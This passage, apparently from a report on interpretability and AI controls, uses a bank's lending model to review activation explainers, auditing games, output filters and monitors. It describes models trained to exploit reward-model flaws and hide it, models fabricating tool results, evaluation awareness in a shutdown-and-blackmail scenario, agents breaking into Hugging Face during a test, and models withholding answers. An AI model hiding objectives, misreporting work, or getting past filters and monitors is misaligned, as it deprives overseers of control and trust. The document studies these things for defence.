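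Results from open models are worse. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' assertions contradicted the text or had no support in it. This measure is strict, because a correct statement about something the model had inferred could also count as unsupported. The different models and judges may explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic's results, but a bank that uses an open model should expect figures closer to these.

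But the same descriptions contained a lot of accurate information. A separate language model that saw only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how a description can be informative but wrong in its details. The text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly described a sentence about someone's real name, but gave three wrong names.

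*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test that is even closer to the bank's problem. A language model had to pick the true description of an activation from a set of alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the model picked the true description in all 320 comparisons. When they were equally fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four claims falsified, it did so in only 56% to 64% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%). A description could therefore be accurate enough to match a refusal to the right applicant but not accurate enough to show whether the cause was her debt or her religion.

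Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor makes a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description correctly rules out up and down. Left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess doesn't improve and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true statement. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation. If the copy suggests either "up" or "right", the description leaves only "right", and the verbaliser is rewarded. On three open models, this method kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in confabulation.

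### Changes to the recipe

Bazzani and Mossing tested several other changes on Qwen3-8B. A standard NLA reads one layer at one token, but some information is easier to find in other layers or at other tokens. With six of the Taboo models, for example, the secret word was easier to recover from earlier layers. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser 28 layers at once and a weighted summary of the activations at all earlier tokens. Adding the layers improved the results on those six models, while the summary mainly helped with estimating when an old book was written.

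For the last 50 of 550 training steps, they also based part of the verbaliser's reward on how accurate another language model judged each description to be. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate. But when they used the same kind of reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, which made them less likely to be false but also less useful. Given a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the NLA trained with this reward throughout mentioned only a "likely university setting".

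The judge used for the reward can compare a description with the text and with the model's likely continuations, but it can't check claims about the model's inner state. It is instructed to neither reward nor penalize such claims. This matters for high-stakes use because an NLA trained this way may become more accurate about what an application contains without becoming more accurate about why the model refused it.

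All the test scores improved during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at naming the technique used to answer a mathematics problem and at estimating when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops information useful to an auditor in favour of information useful to the reconstructor.

In one of their tests, the question was whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Of their tests, this is the closest to asking whether a pilgrimage caused a refusal. Scores on it did not improve after the first 100 steps or with any of the changes. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

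### The cost of reading a long file

Running an NLA takes a lot of computation because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run one on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. For a loan file of 3,000 tokens, an NLA that read every token would write 1.5 million tokens of description. If it read only the last ten tokens, it would write 5,000 tokens per applicant. A computer could manage that, but it is far too much for a loan officer to read for each of 300,000 refusals. Another language model would have to summarise the descriptions, and it could add mistakes of its own.

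Training an NLA takes more compute than training an oracle. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 GPU-hours to train an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning stage of an NLA for the much smaller Gemma-3-27B took 576 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for a day and a half).

Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens reduces the running cost. With windows of 256 tokens, a 3,000-token file needs 12 descriptions, and Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the NLA to read such averages. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. When Qwen3-8B had invented a fact, signs of this appeared throughout the passage, so wider windows made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage. The secret word in Taboo was concentrated at one point, so it became harder to find as the window grew. A single mention of a pilgrimage could be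 missed for the same reason.

### The workspace and other ways to read it

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a theory about which internal information a model can put into words. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory as holding that a model keeps information in a "workspace" within its activations while it processes a text. Gurnee and colleagues read the workspace with the J-lens, a method that produces a list of words for an activation. In one transcript, an AI assistant called Alex has learned that the company will wipe it at five o'clock. At a colon in an email's timestamp, the J-lens listed "survival" in English and similar words in Chinese.

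De Schamphelaere and colleagues developed a different method, in which a model writes a new piece of text that produces nearly the same activation as the one under study. The advantage is that anyone can check the result by running the original model on the new text and comparing the activations. They tested this example writer, an NLA and the J-lens on an open model with 27 billion parameters. Some of the prompts were passages about a concept they never named, such as one that evoked war through a telegram and a ration book. Others were factual questions with an unstated middle step. The table gives the share of prompts for which each method named the missing concept:

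| Method | Unstated concept (102 prompts) | Unstated middle step (92 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| NLA | 48% | 82% |
| Example writer | 28% | 50% |
| J-lens, one layer | 11% | 21% |
| J-lens, eight layers | 16% | 41% |

The NLA had more chances to succeed, because its descriptions were about four times as long as the example writer's texts, and the J-lens gave only ten words per layer. The bank might still prefer the shorter outputs, despite their lower scores, if they were easier to verify. But a matching activation shows only that the new text has a similar effect at that point in the model. If the example writer produced a letter about a religious festival, the bank would know that the activation resembled the one for such a letter, but not whether the resemblance had anything to do with the refusal.

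### Training a model to explain itself

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the results of experiments as training data. In one task, they gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A" and recorded whether its answer changed when they removed the hint. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the result. The copy correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would become 83% of the time, compared with 9% for Qwen3-8B before this training. Llama 3.1 8B, given the same training, was right 58% of the time, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

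They found a similar advantage in two other tasks. The first was predicting the effect of replacing part of the model's activations, where the scores were 64% for Qwen3-8B and 54% for Llama. The second was describing what a feature stands for. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B described Llama's features better than Qwen3-8B did, and it reached most of its final score after training on under 1% of the available features. This could make labelling the features in an attribution graph much less work.

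The bank could train a copy of its lending model to predict whether the model would still refuse an applicant if the sentence about the pilgrimage were deleted. But running the copy takes about as much computing as deleting the sentence and rerunning the real model, which gives the actual answer. Training a copy is more useful for questions that are hard to answer by experiment, but the copy's mistakes on those questions are also the hardest to detect. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes uses, people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

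## Testing whether an explanation names the real cause

Explanation methods are easiest to test in auditing games, because the testers know which flaw they planted. Testing is harder when nobody planted the behaviour. Any prejudice in the bank's model, for example, would have come from ordinary training, and nobody would have a record of it. Claims about something unobservable, such as whether the model suspected an applicant of lying, are the hardest to test.

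### Flaws that researchers planted

The model that answered "Chocolate" when asked what to put in a soup came from an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the first stage of its training included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The flaws included a bias toward chocolate and a bias against advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

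An investigator wins by discovering that the model behaves oddly because it knows about these flaws and exploits them. Listing its odd habits isn't enough. The bank would face the same problem if it noticed that its model refused many applicants who mentioned a pilgrimage, but didn't know whether the reason was their religion or the money they had spent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this task to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and use tools. Success in earlier work had depended on access to the model's training data, but with an NLA the agent could succeed without it. Typically, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model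 bias.

The NLA had some advantages here that it might not have elsewhere. It started as a copy of the flawed model, so it may already have contained the idea it reported. The result also depended on the layer, because NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. When the agent could search the text from the first stage of training, it found the invented study almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

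*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more widely, using 56 test models made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and secret loyalty to a country. The researchers planted the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. They made one model for each combination.

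An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer begun for the model, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
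| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write many varied prompts, run them all on the model being tested, and return the results to the agent. None of them examines the tested model's internals. The best one has that model continue a piece of text instead of responding in a chat, which may bring out information it has learned not to reveal as an assistant.

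Tools that read or change activations helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of preventing confession. On models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Activation oracles were among the better of these tools, while sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

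Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it. A loan officer reading several pages of NLA descriptions could fail in the same ways. She would also have less room for error, because the agent could make ten guesses and she can't list ten possible reasons in a refusal letter.

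Planted flaws may also be unusually easy to detect from inside. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after further training on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

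where h is the activation at that token. The text had nothing to do with the subject of the training, so δ should reveal little about it. But when they translated δ into words, a model trained on risky financial advice gave "stocks" and "investments", and a model trained on false facts about baking gave "Culinary". Adding δ to a model's activations made it write text similar to its training data. An agent that had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general subject of the training as agents that could only prompt the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

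Minder and colleagues suspect a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns to expect the subject everywhere because every training example shares it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. A tool can therefore do well in an auditing game by detecting traces of the training that planted the flaw. The bank's model would probably have learned any religious prejudice from examples scattered through a huge, varied body of text, which is much less likely to leave such a trace. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise found that how easily tools can interpret a test model depends strongly on how its makers trained it.

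### Behaviour that nobody planted

A tool that explains a model's behaviour should help someone predict what would change it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders this way in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, using behaviour that arose by itself. They had no obvious reason to want a bad result, since Karvonen also led the work on activation oracles and Ong helped develop NLAs.

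The researchers first needed a large set of behaviours with known causes, so they built an automated pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find them. The model under study answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, 30 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, flags anything unexpected, and writes a yes-or-no question to check whether a given answer shows the behaviour. An agent then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers, and has a separate model apply the same question to them. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline drops weakly supported explanations.

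In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function calculates

⌊random × max⌋ + min

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, claiming for example that the result was between 2 and 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

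The agent also tested other explanations. The error still appeared in about 93% of answers when the prompt contained only the function, so the rest of the script was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters did lowered the error rate only to 73%. The names "max" and "min" had evidently biased Gemma toward a range that ended near the maximum, even though its step-by-step working was correct.

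Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If r₀ is the rate with the original prompt and r₁ the rate with the edited one, they labelled a claim

true if |r₁ − r₀| ≥ 50 points, and false if |r₁ − r₀| ≤ 15 points

and discarded everything in between. This keeps chance from deciding the labels. With 30 answers to each prompt, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a shift of 15 points could easily be noise, but one of 50 points almost certainly isn't. The false claims are still plausible, because each describes an edit that the agent thought worth trying.

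Removing vague, confounded and unrepeatable cases left 1,294 claims about Gemma. A language model then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true, once with only the conversation and again with up to five calls to one of the tools. The table gives the chance that the language model rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
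|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any model's predictions, and two tools made Gemini's clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result when they studied Qwen3-8B instead of Gemma, both with and without written reasoning. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference. They also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

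The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never connected the two. They explicitly stated the causal link for only three (0.6%) of the 479 true claims that Karvonen and colleagues examined. Checking every token, rather than just those the predicting model had chosen, raised this to only 1.2%. Weaker hints of a link appeared for 47% of the true claims but also for 30% of the false ones, and they added almost nothing to what the predicting model could learn from the conversation.

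The descriptions did affect the predictions. After using the NLA, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually because it decided the edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The drop on true claims is the dangerous change for the bank, because it corresponds to deciding that an applicant's religion had no effect when it did.

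In one of the mistakes, a user asked about the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the prompt, where it appeared only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions suggested that the name came from an association with famous streamers. Opus 4.8 therefore predicted that changing the default would make no difference, but this eliminated the behaviour. The NLA had suggested a plausible but false cause, as "missed payment" would be if the model had actually refused the applicant because of her pilgrimage.

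Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with auditing games to where the cause lies. A planted flaw often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt. Natural behaviour is usually caused by something in the prompt, which would appear in the activations whether or not it had any effect.

The tools could only read activations, because a model that could edit the prompt or the activations would be running the experiment whose result it had to predict. The test therefore provides little evidence about steering, or about attribution graphs followed by interventions. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit. Finally, the test discards moderate shifts, those between 15 and 50 points, which could still change a borderline loan decision.

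The test is also only a proxy for the cases where interpretability matters most. Anyone who can run the model can try an edit, so the tools are most valuable where no edit would settle the question. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as evidence against the tools in those cases. This is reasonable, although a tool might be better at detecting a suspicion in the activations than at identifying which sentence caused a decision.

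Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. The trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8, which made its predictions from reading the conversation. But after the same training, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each predicted their own behaviour no better than the other model predicted it. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-explanation with the same pair of models, and it isn't clear why the results differ. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write full explanations instead, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

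### Whether the cause was easy to guess

People often defend these tools by saying that they suggest hypotheses, which can then be tested in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the tool was needed even to suggest the hypotheses in the four NLA case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published. Three of the cases were the Russian replies, the misreported 491 and the planned rhyme. In the fourth, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem although its own working led to the right one, apparently because it had memorised the wrong answer in training.

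They described each behaviour, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training had ended before the case studies appeared. Each model gave its five best guesses at the cause in each of ten attempts. Both models put the published cause of the misreported 491 first every time. The weakest result was Opus 4.5's on the Russian replies, where its first three guesses still included the cause in six of ten attempts.

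The test covered only four cases, and Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally hinted at the answers. But the result fits the loan example. Anyone who reads the letter could guess that the pilgrimage, the missed payment or the debt caused the refusal. The hard part is deciding which one did, and the tools did not help with that. They may still be worth running over thousands of applications to flag something strange that nobody was looking for.

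### Beliefs that nobody can observe

Language models sometimes recognise that they are taking a safety test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently because of it. If a model doesn't mention the test, there is no direct way to find out whether it believed it was being tested. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA described the scenario as "constructed" to manipulate the model.

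The researchers could not check the NLA's readings against the model's actual belief, so they changed things that should affect the belief and looked at whether the readings changed too. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens of the model's response. They counted the model as aware if another language model classified at least one description as referring to a test. Two of the researchers compared that model's classifications with their own on 186 descriptions and found 97% agreement.

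The simplest comparison was between tests and real use. The NLA readings flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. The readings flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 sets from tests, and in seven of those ten sets the model never mentioned a test. In another experiment, the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, using a direction computed from a prompt stating that the model was being tested. On all six tests they tried, the rate rose when they steered towards awareness and fell when they steered away.

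They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results support the claim that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness of being tested, but they don't show how strongly the model believes it. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and the rule of flagging a transcript if any one of 50 tokens shows awareness is arbitrary. In the blackmail test, the model mentioned being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The NLA found no sign of awareness even in tokens right next to those remarks.

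The NLA may also have been detecting text that looks like a test, whether or not the model had inferred anything from it. Neither experiment fully excludes this, because realistic rewriting removes those signs and steering puts information about testing directly into the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the NLA receives only one activation at a time, so it has little from which to infer anything itself.

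The bank could use the same approach to check a reading that its model "suspected the applicant of hiding something". It could compare files with and without signs of fraud, or have someone rewrite a suspicious letter to sound more open, and see whether the readings change. Even if the readings changed, the bank would not know whether the suspicion caused the refusal.

Bazzani and Mossing built two tests that resemble such questions but have a known answer. One is the hint test, on which their changes to NLAs had not helped. It gives Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the right option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen picks the marked option in the last question, the NLA has to help show whether the square caused the mistake. Bazzani and Mossing found the true answer by removing the square. They collected 438 cases in which Qwen then answered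 correctly and 438 in which it still made the same mistake.

This test depends on what Qwen would have done without the square, so, as with CHIVE, the NLA has to connect something in the prompt to the answer. It would be easier to test only whether the square marked the right option, which is a fact about the text.

A description of one token may also miss an influence that passes through others. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) gave two models accounts of ethical disputes and suggested in the prompt that the writer was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%. Much of its influence passed through spaces, punctuation and the wording of the question. An officer who ran an NLA only on the sentence about the pilgrimage might therefore miss an influence carried by other tokens.

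In their other test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the tasks in which Qwen reliably made up a result and didn't admit it, then checked whether the NLA described the result as fake, as in "mock license records". The NLA described results as fake only about 1% of the time on honest transcripts. Results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

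### Checking the reason in a refusal letter

For most loan decisions, the bank can use the method that gave CHIVE its correct answers. It edits the application, runs the model again, and compares the result with the reason in the letter. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it works even if another company owns the model and the bank can only send it text. Suppose that the letter gives the applicant's debt as the reason for refusal, and the officer wonders about the pilgrimage. She could proceed as follows:

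1. Write down what the stated reason predicts before running anything. If debt was the reason, lower debt should lead to approval, and replacing the pilgrimage with a holiday of the same cost should change nothing.
2. Run the original application 30 times, because a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same file.
3. Make one edit at a time, and have a colleague who doesn't know the results check that nothing else has changed.
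4. Reword the letter without changing any facts, to see how much the decision depends on wording alone.
5. Run each version 30 times and compare the refusals with the predictions.

The results might look like this:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 28 |
| Letter reworded, same facts | 27 |
| Lower debt | 3 |
| Pilgrimage replaced by a holiday of the same cost | 9 |

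The letter's reason is incomplete because the first prediction holds but the second doesn't. Lower debt would have got her the loan, but a different kind of trip usually would have too. The reworded letter shows that changing the wording alone wasn't enough to change the decision.

Thirty runs are enough to find a large effect like this one, but not a small one. To detect a shift of 5 points with a standard error of 2.5, the officer would need about 800 runs of each version. If the model gives its decision without writing anything first, and she can see its scores for approval and refusal, she can compare the gap between the two scores in a single run of each version. For a model that writes its reasoning first, she could use a technique from Im and colleagues, who keep one written response fixed and compare the probability of each next token with and without the edit. This might show that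 the word "irresponsible" becomes more likely when the letter mentions a pilgrimage, even if the decision stays the same.

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause. If a loan applicant's debt and religion were each enough for a refusal, the model would still refuse her after either one was changed, and both would look irrelevant. The bank would have to change them together as well as separately. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the bank could limit the paired tests to those that include a forbidden ground for refusal, such as religion.

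The cost is manageable. A full CHIVE investigation cost Karvonen and colleagues about $1.90 in Claude fees, not counting the cost of running the model under study. At that price, investigating all 300,000 refusals would cost about $570,000 a year, though long loan files would cost more. The bank could instead run a fixed set of edits, one for each of ten forbidden grounds, which gives 11 versions of each application including the original. Running each version 30 times would take 99 million runs a year. If the bank can compare margins, it needs to run each version only once, for a total of 3.3 million runs.

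The method still depends on someone thinking of the right edit, and an impression that comes from her whole letter is hard to change in isolation. Someone could rewrite the letter in a more confident tone with the same facts, but the officer couldn't be sure the rewrite changed only that impression.

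## Controls that read text: output filters and written reasoning

AI companies mostly rely on controls that are simpler than counterfactual tests and read only text. One is an output filter, which blocks forbidden text. Another is a monitor, which is a person or second model that reads the first model's written reasoning. The bank could use either control without access to the model's activations.

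### How developers build a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each filter is based on a written policy, the "constitution", which lists kinds of text to block and to allow. For example, it forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of high-school chemistry. Without the list of permitted text, the filters would block too many harmless requests.

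A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes questions on every topic in the policy, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate the examples, paraphrase them or disguise them with known tricks, so that the classifier doesn't depend on particular wording. The developers also add ordinary harmless questions. If a new danger appears, they can revise the policy and generate new examples from it.

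The bank might write a policy for its refusal letters that permits debt, income and missed payments as reasons, and forbids religion, national origin and details about other customers. A language model could then write sample letters that follow the policy and others that break it.

The classifier is itself a language model, with an extra output that gives a score after every token. The score pₜ is the estimated probability that the complete text will be forbidden, given its first t tokens. For each example, training reduces the sum

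−Σ [y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ)]

where y is 1 if the complete text is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed, and the sum runs over all the tokens. (Sharma and colleagues add a term that also trains the classifier to predict the next token.) Because y describes the complete text, the classifier learns to estimate how an unfinished text will turn out. If half of the training texts with a certain opening are forbidden, the best score for that opening is 0.5.

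The system stops the text as soon as the score passes a threshold. One of the bank's letters might get these scores:

| Letter so far | Score |
|---|---|
| We have refused your application because | 0.02 |
| We have refused your application because you missed a payment | 0.03 |
| We have refused your application because you missed a payment during your pilgrimage | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the letter would stop at "pilgrimage". A chatbot needs a score for every token because its users read the words as they appear, but the bank could wait for the complete letter and score it once.

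The threshold determines how many forbidden texts the filter misses and how many acceptable ones it blocks. Suppose the bank tests its filter on 100 forbidden letters and 10,000 acceptable ones:

| Threshold | Forbidden letters blocked | Acceptable letters blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72 of 100 | 4 of 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 91 of 100 | 50 of 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 99 of 100 | 900 of 10,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 blocks eight more forbidden letters, but also 850 more acceptable ones. The bank would need a better classifier to block more forbidden letters and fewer acceptable ones. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers, and classifiers trained on more examples, caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms under set caps. On one public set of conversations, for instance, the filters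 could add at most half a percentage point to the refusal rate.

### Error rates of the 2025 filters

Anthropic first built a prototype and invited 405 people to break it, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. By the researchers' estimate, the participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They submitted 113 reports, none of which described a method that got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. At that rate, a filter would block about 440,000 of the bank's million letters a year.

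A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. Sharma and colleagues gave it a longer list of permitted topics, more varied training examples and new thresholds. They tested it on attack methods they had deliberately left out of the training data. These attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filter and less than 5% of the time with it. The filter raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

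This partly answers Amodei's objection that developers can learn of a trick only by coming across it. The filter stopped most attacks of kinds it was not trained on, but it missed some, and nobody could have listed those in advance.

The 0.38-point increase was measured on 5,000 real conversations, so it amounts to only 19 extra refusals. The increase was larger for chemistry questions, where people with legitimate reasons to ask would notice it. If the bank's filter had the same false alarm rate, it would stop about 3,800 acceptable letters a year, which a small team could review.

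The figure for missed attacks is less certain. The human testers attacked the prototype, while the later version was tested only automatically. Attackers also choose their inputs, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and a good record against 183 people doesn't limit what the next person might achieve. A filter can also fail because of the software around it. During the human tests, an implementation error briefly let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

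### Filters on the strongest models of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection around Astra, the company's most capable public model, released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests, and separate classifiers make it harder to get harmful help from the model. When outside customers use Astra with tools, a monitor also reads the requests, the model's reasoning, its actions and their results, and flags misaligned behaviour, such as getting around a security control. OpenAI says this monitoring takes significant computing power.

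The card gives some idea of how often such a monitor raises flags. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and ran the monitor on the results. The monitor rated 34 of them (0.063%) at severity 3 or higher on a scale up to 4. Severity 3 includes deleting stored data without asking. At that rate, the bank would get about 630 flags per million decisions, few enough for people to read every one. But the figure does not show how many bad actions the monitor missed.

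Filters can also block legitimate work. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although it did not investigate this.

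The investigators were using GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, to analyse the records, and the same classifiers interfered until OpenAI provided a version without the classifiers. METR calls this access crucial to its work. Text about an attack can look much the same whether the writer is carrying it out or studying it, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers may also stop investigators. A filter that blocks discussion of forged documents could similarly hinder the bank's fraud team.

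### What makes a filter blunt

An output filter can only pass or block a text, so it can't correct a bad decision. It also checks only the text, not the process that produced it. If a model decides a case based on religion but its letter cites debt, a filter that works as intended will still pass the letter.

A filter can even hide the problem. Suppose the model's first draft mentions the pilgrimage, so the filter blocks it and the bank's system has the model write another. The second draft mentions only the missed payment, and the filter passes it. The model still refuses the applicant for the same reason, but the letter no longer contains any evidence of it. The bank should therefore treat a blocked letter as a reason to investigate the decision, instead of just having the letter reworded.

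Asking the filter to explain its verdicts doesn't solve this. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) warn that a classifier's explanation can be fluent without reflecting what caused its verdict, although one can at least check whether the explanation is grounded in the input. The applicant's debt is in her file, so a letter that cites it would pass that check too.

Many outputs, however, are harmful regardless of why the model wrote them. A letter that reveals another customer's balance breaches confidentiality, and instructions for making a weapon are dangerous. In such cases the filter prevents the harm, while an explanation would help the developers fix the model.

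Filters are also much easier to evaluate than explanations. Someone can usually check a filter's decision by reading the text and comparing it with the policy, whereas checking an explanation requires establishing what caused the model's decision, which may take many runs of the model. Anthropic could therefore measure its filter's false alarms on a random sample of real conversations. Most tests of explanation methods have instead used planted flaws or texts that researchers selected. Karvonen and colleagues used mostly real conversations, but the tools did not help in that test.

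So the bank could state a tested false alarm rate for its filter and set the threshold according to how many alarms its staff can review. It can't yet do either for the truth of the reasons in its letters. The filter's advantage is smaller for missed cases, because Anthropic's figure for missed attacks came from attacks that researchers constructed, since nobody has a complete list of the successful attacks in real traffic. All of these error rates measure how well a filter detects forbidden text, so they don't show how well it would detect decisions made for forbidden reasons.

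### Refusal training, instructions and human approval

Developers also train models themselves to refuse harmful requests. This needs no separate classifier, but it can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. When OpenAI's own safety testers asked Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about biology, it scored 63%. Counting refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct raised the score to 90%, so Astra had withheld a full answer to about 16 questions.

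Refusal training matters to the bank mainly as a defence against applicants who put instructions to the model in their letters. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks in its automated tests, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside company, Gray Swan, allowed up to 15 attempts in each scenario and estimated that attackers would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Gray Swan's test is closer to the situation of a bank that lets people reapply without limit.

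A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company using a model puts before every request. The bank could use one to forbid its model to consider religion. OpenAI tested a similar control with instructions that told models when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The tests put the models in simulated workplaces with deliberately confusing tasks, so the rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use:

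| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no instructions | Sol, with instructions | Astra, no instructions | Astra, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
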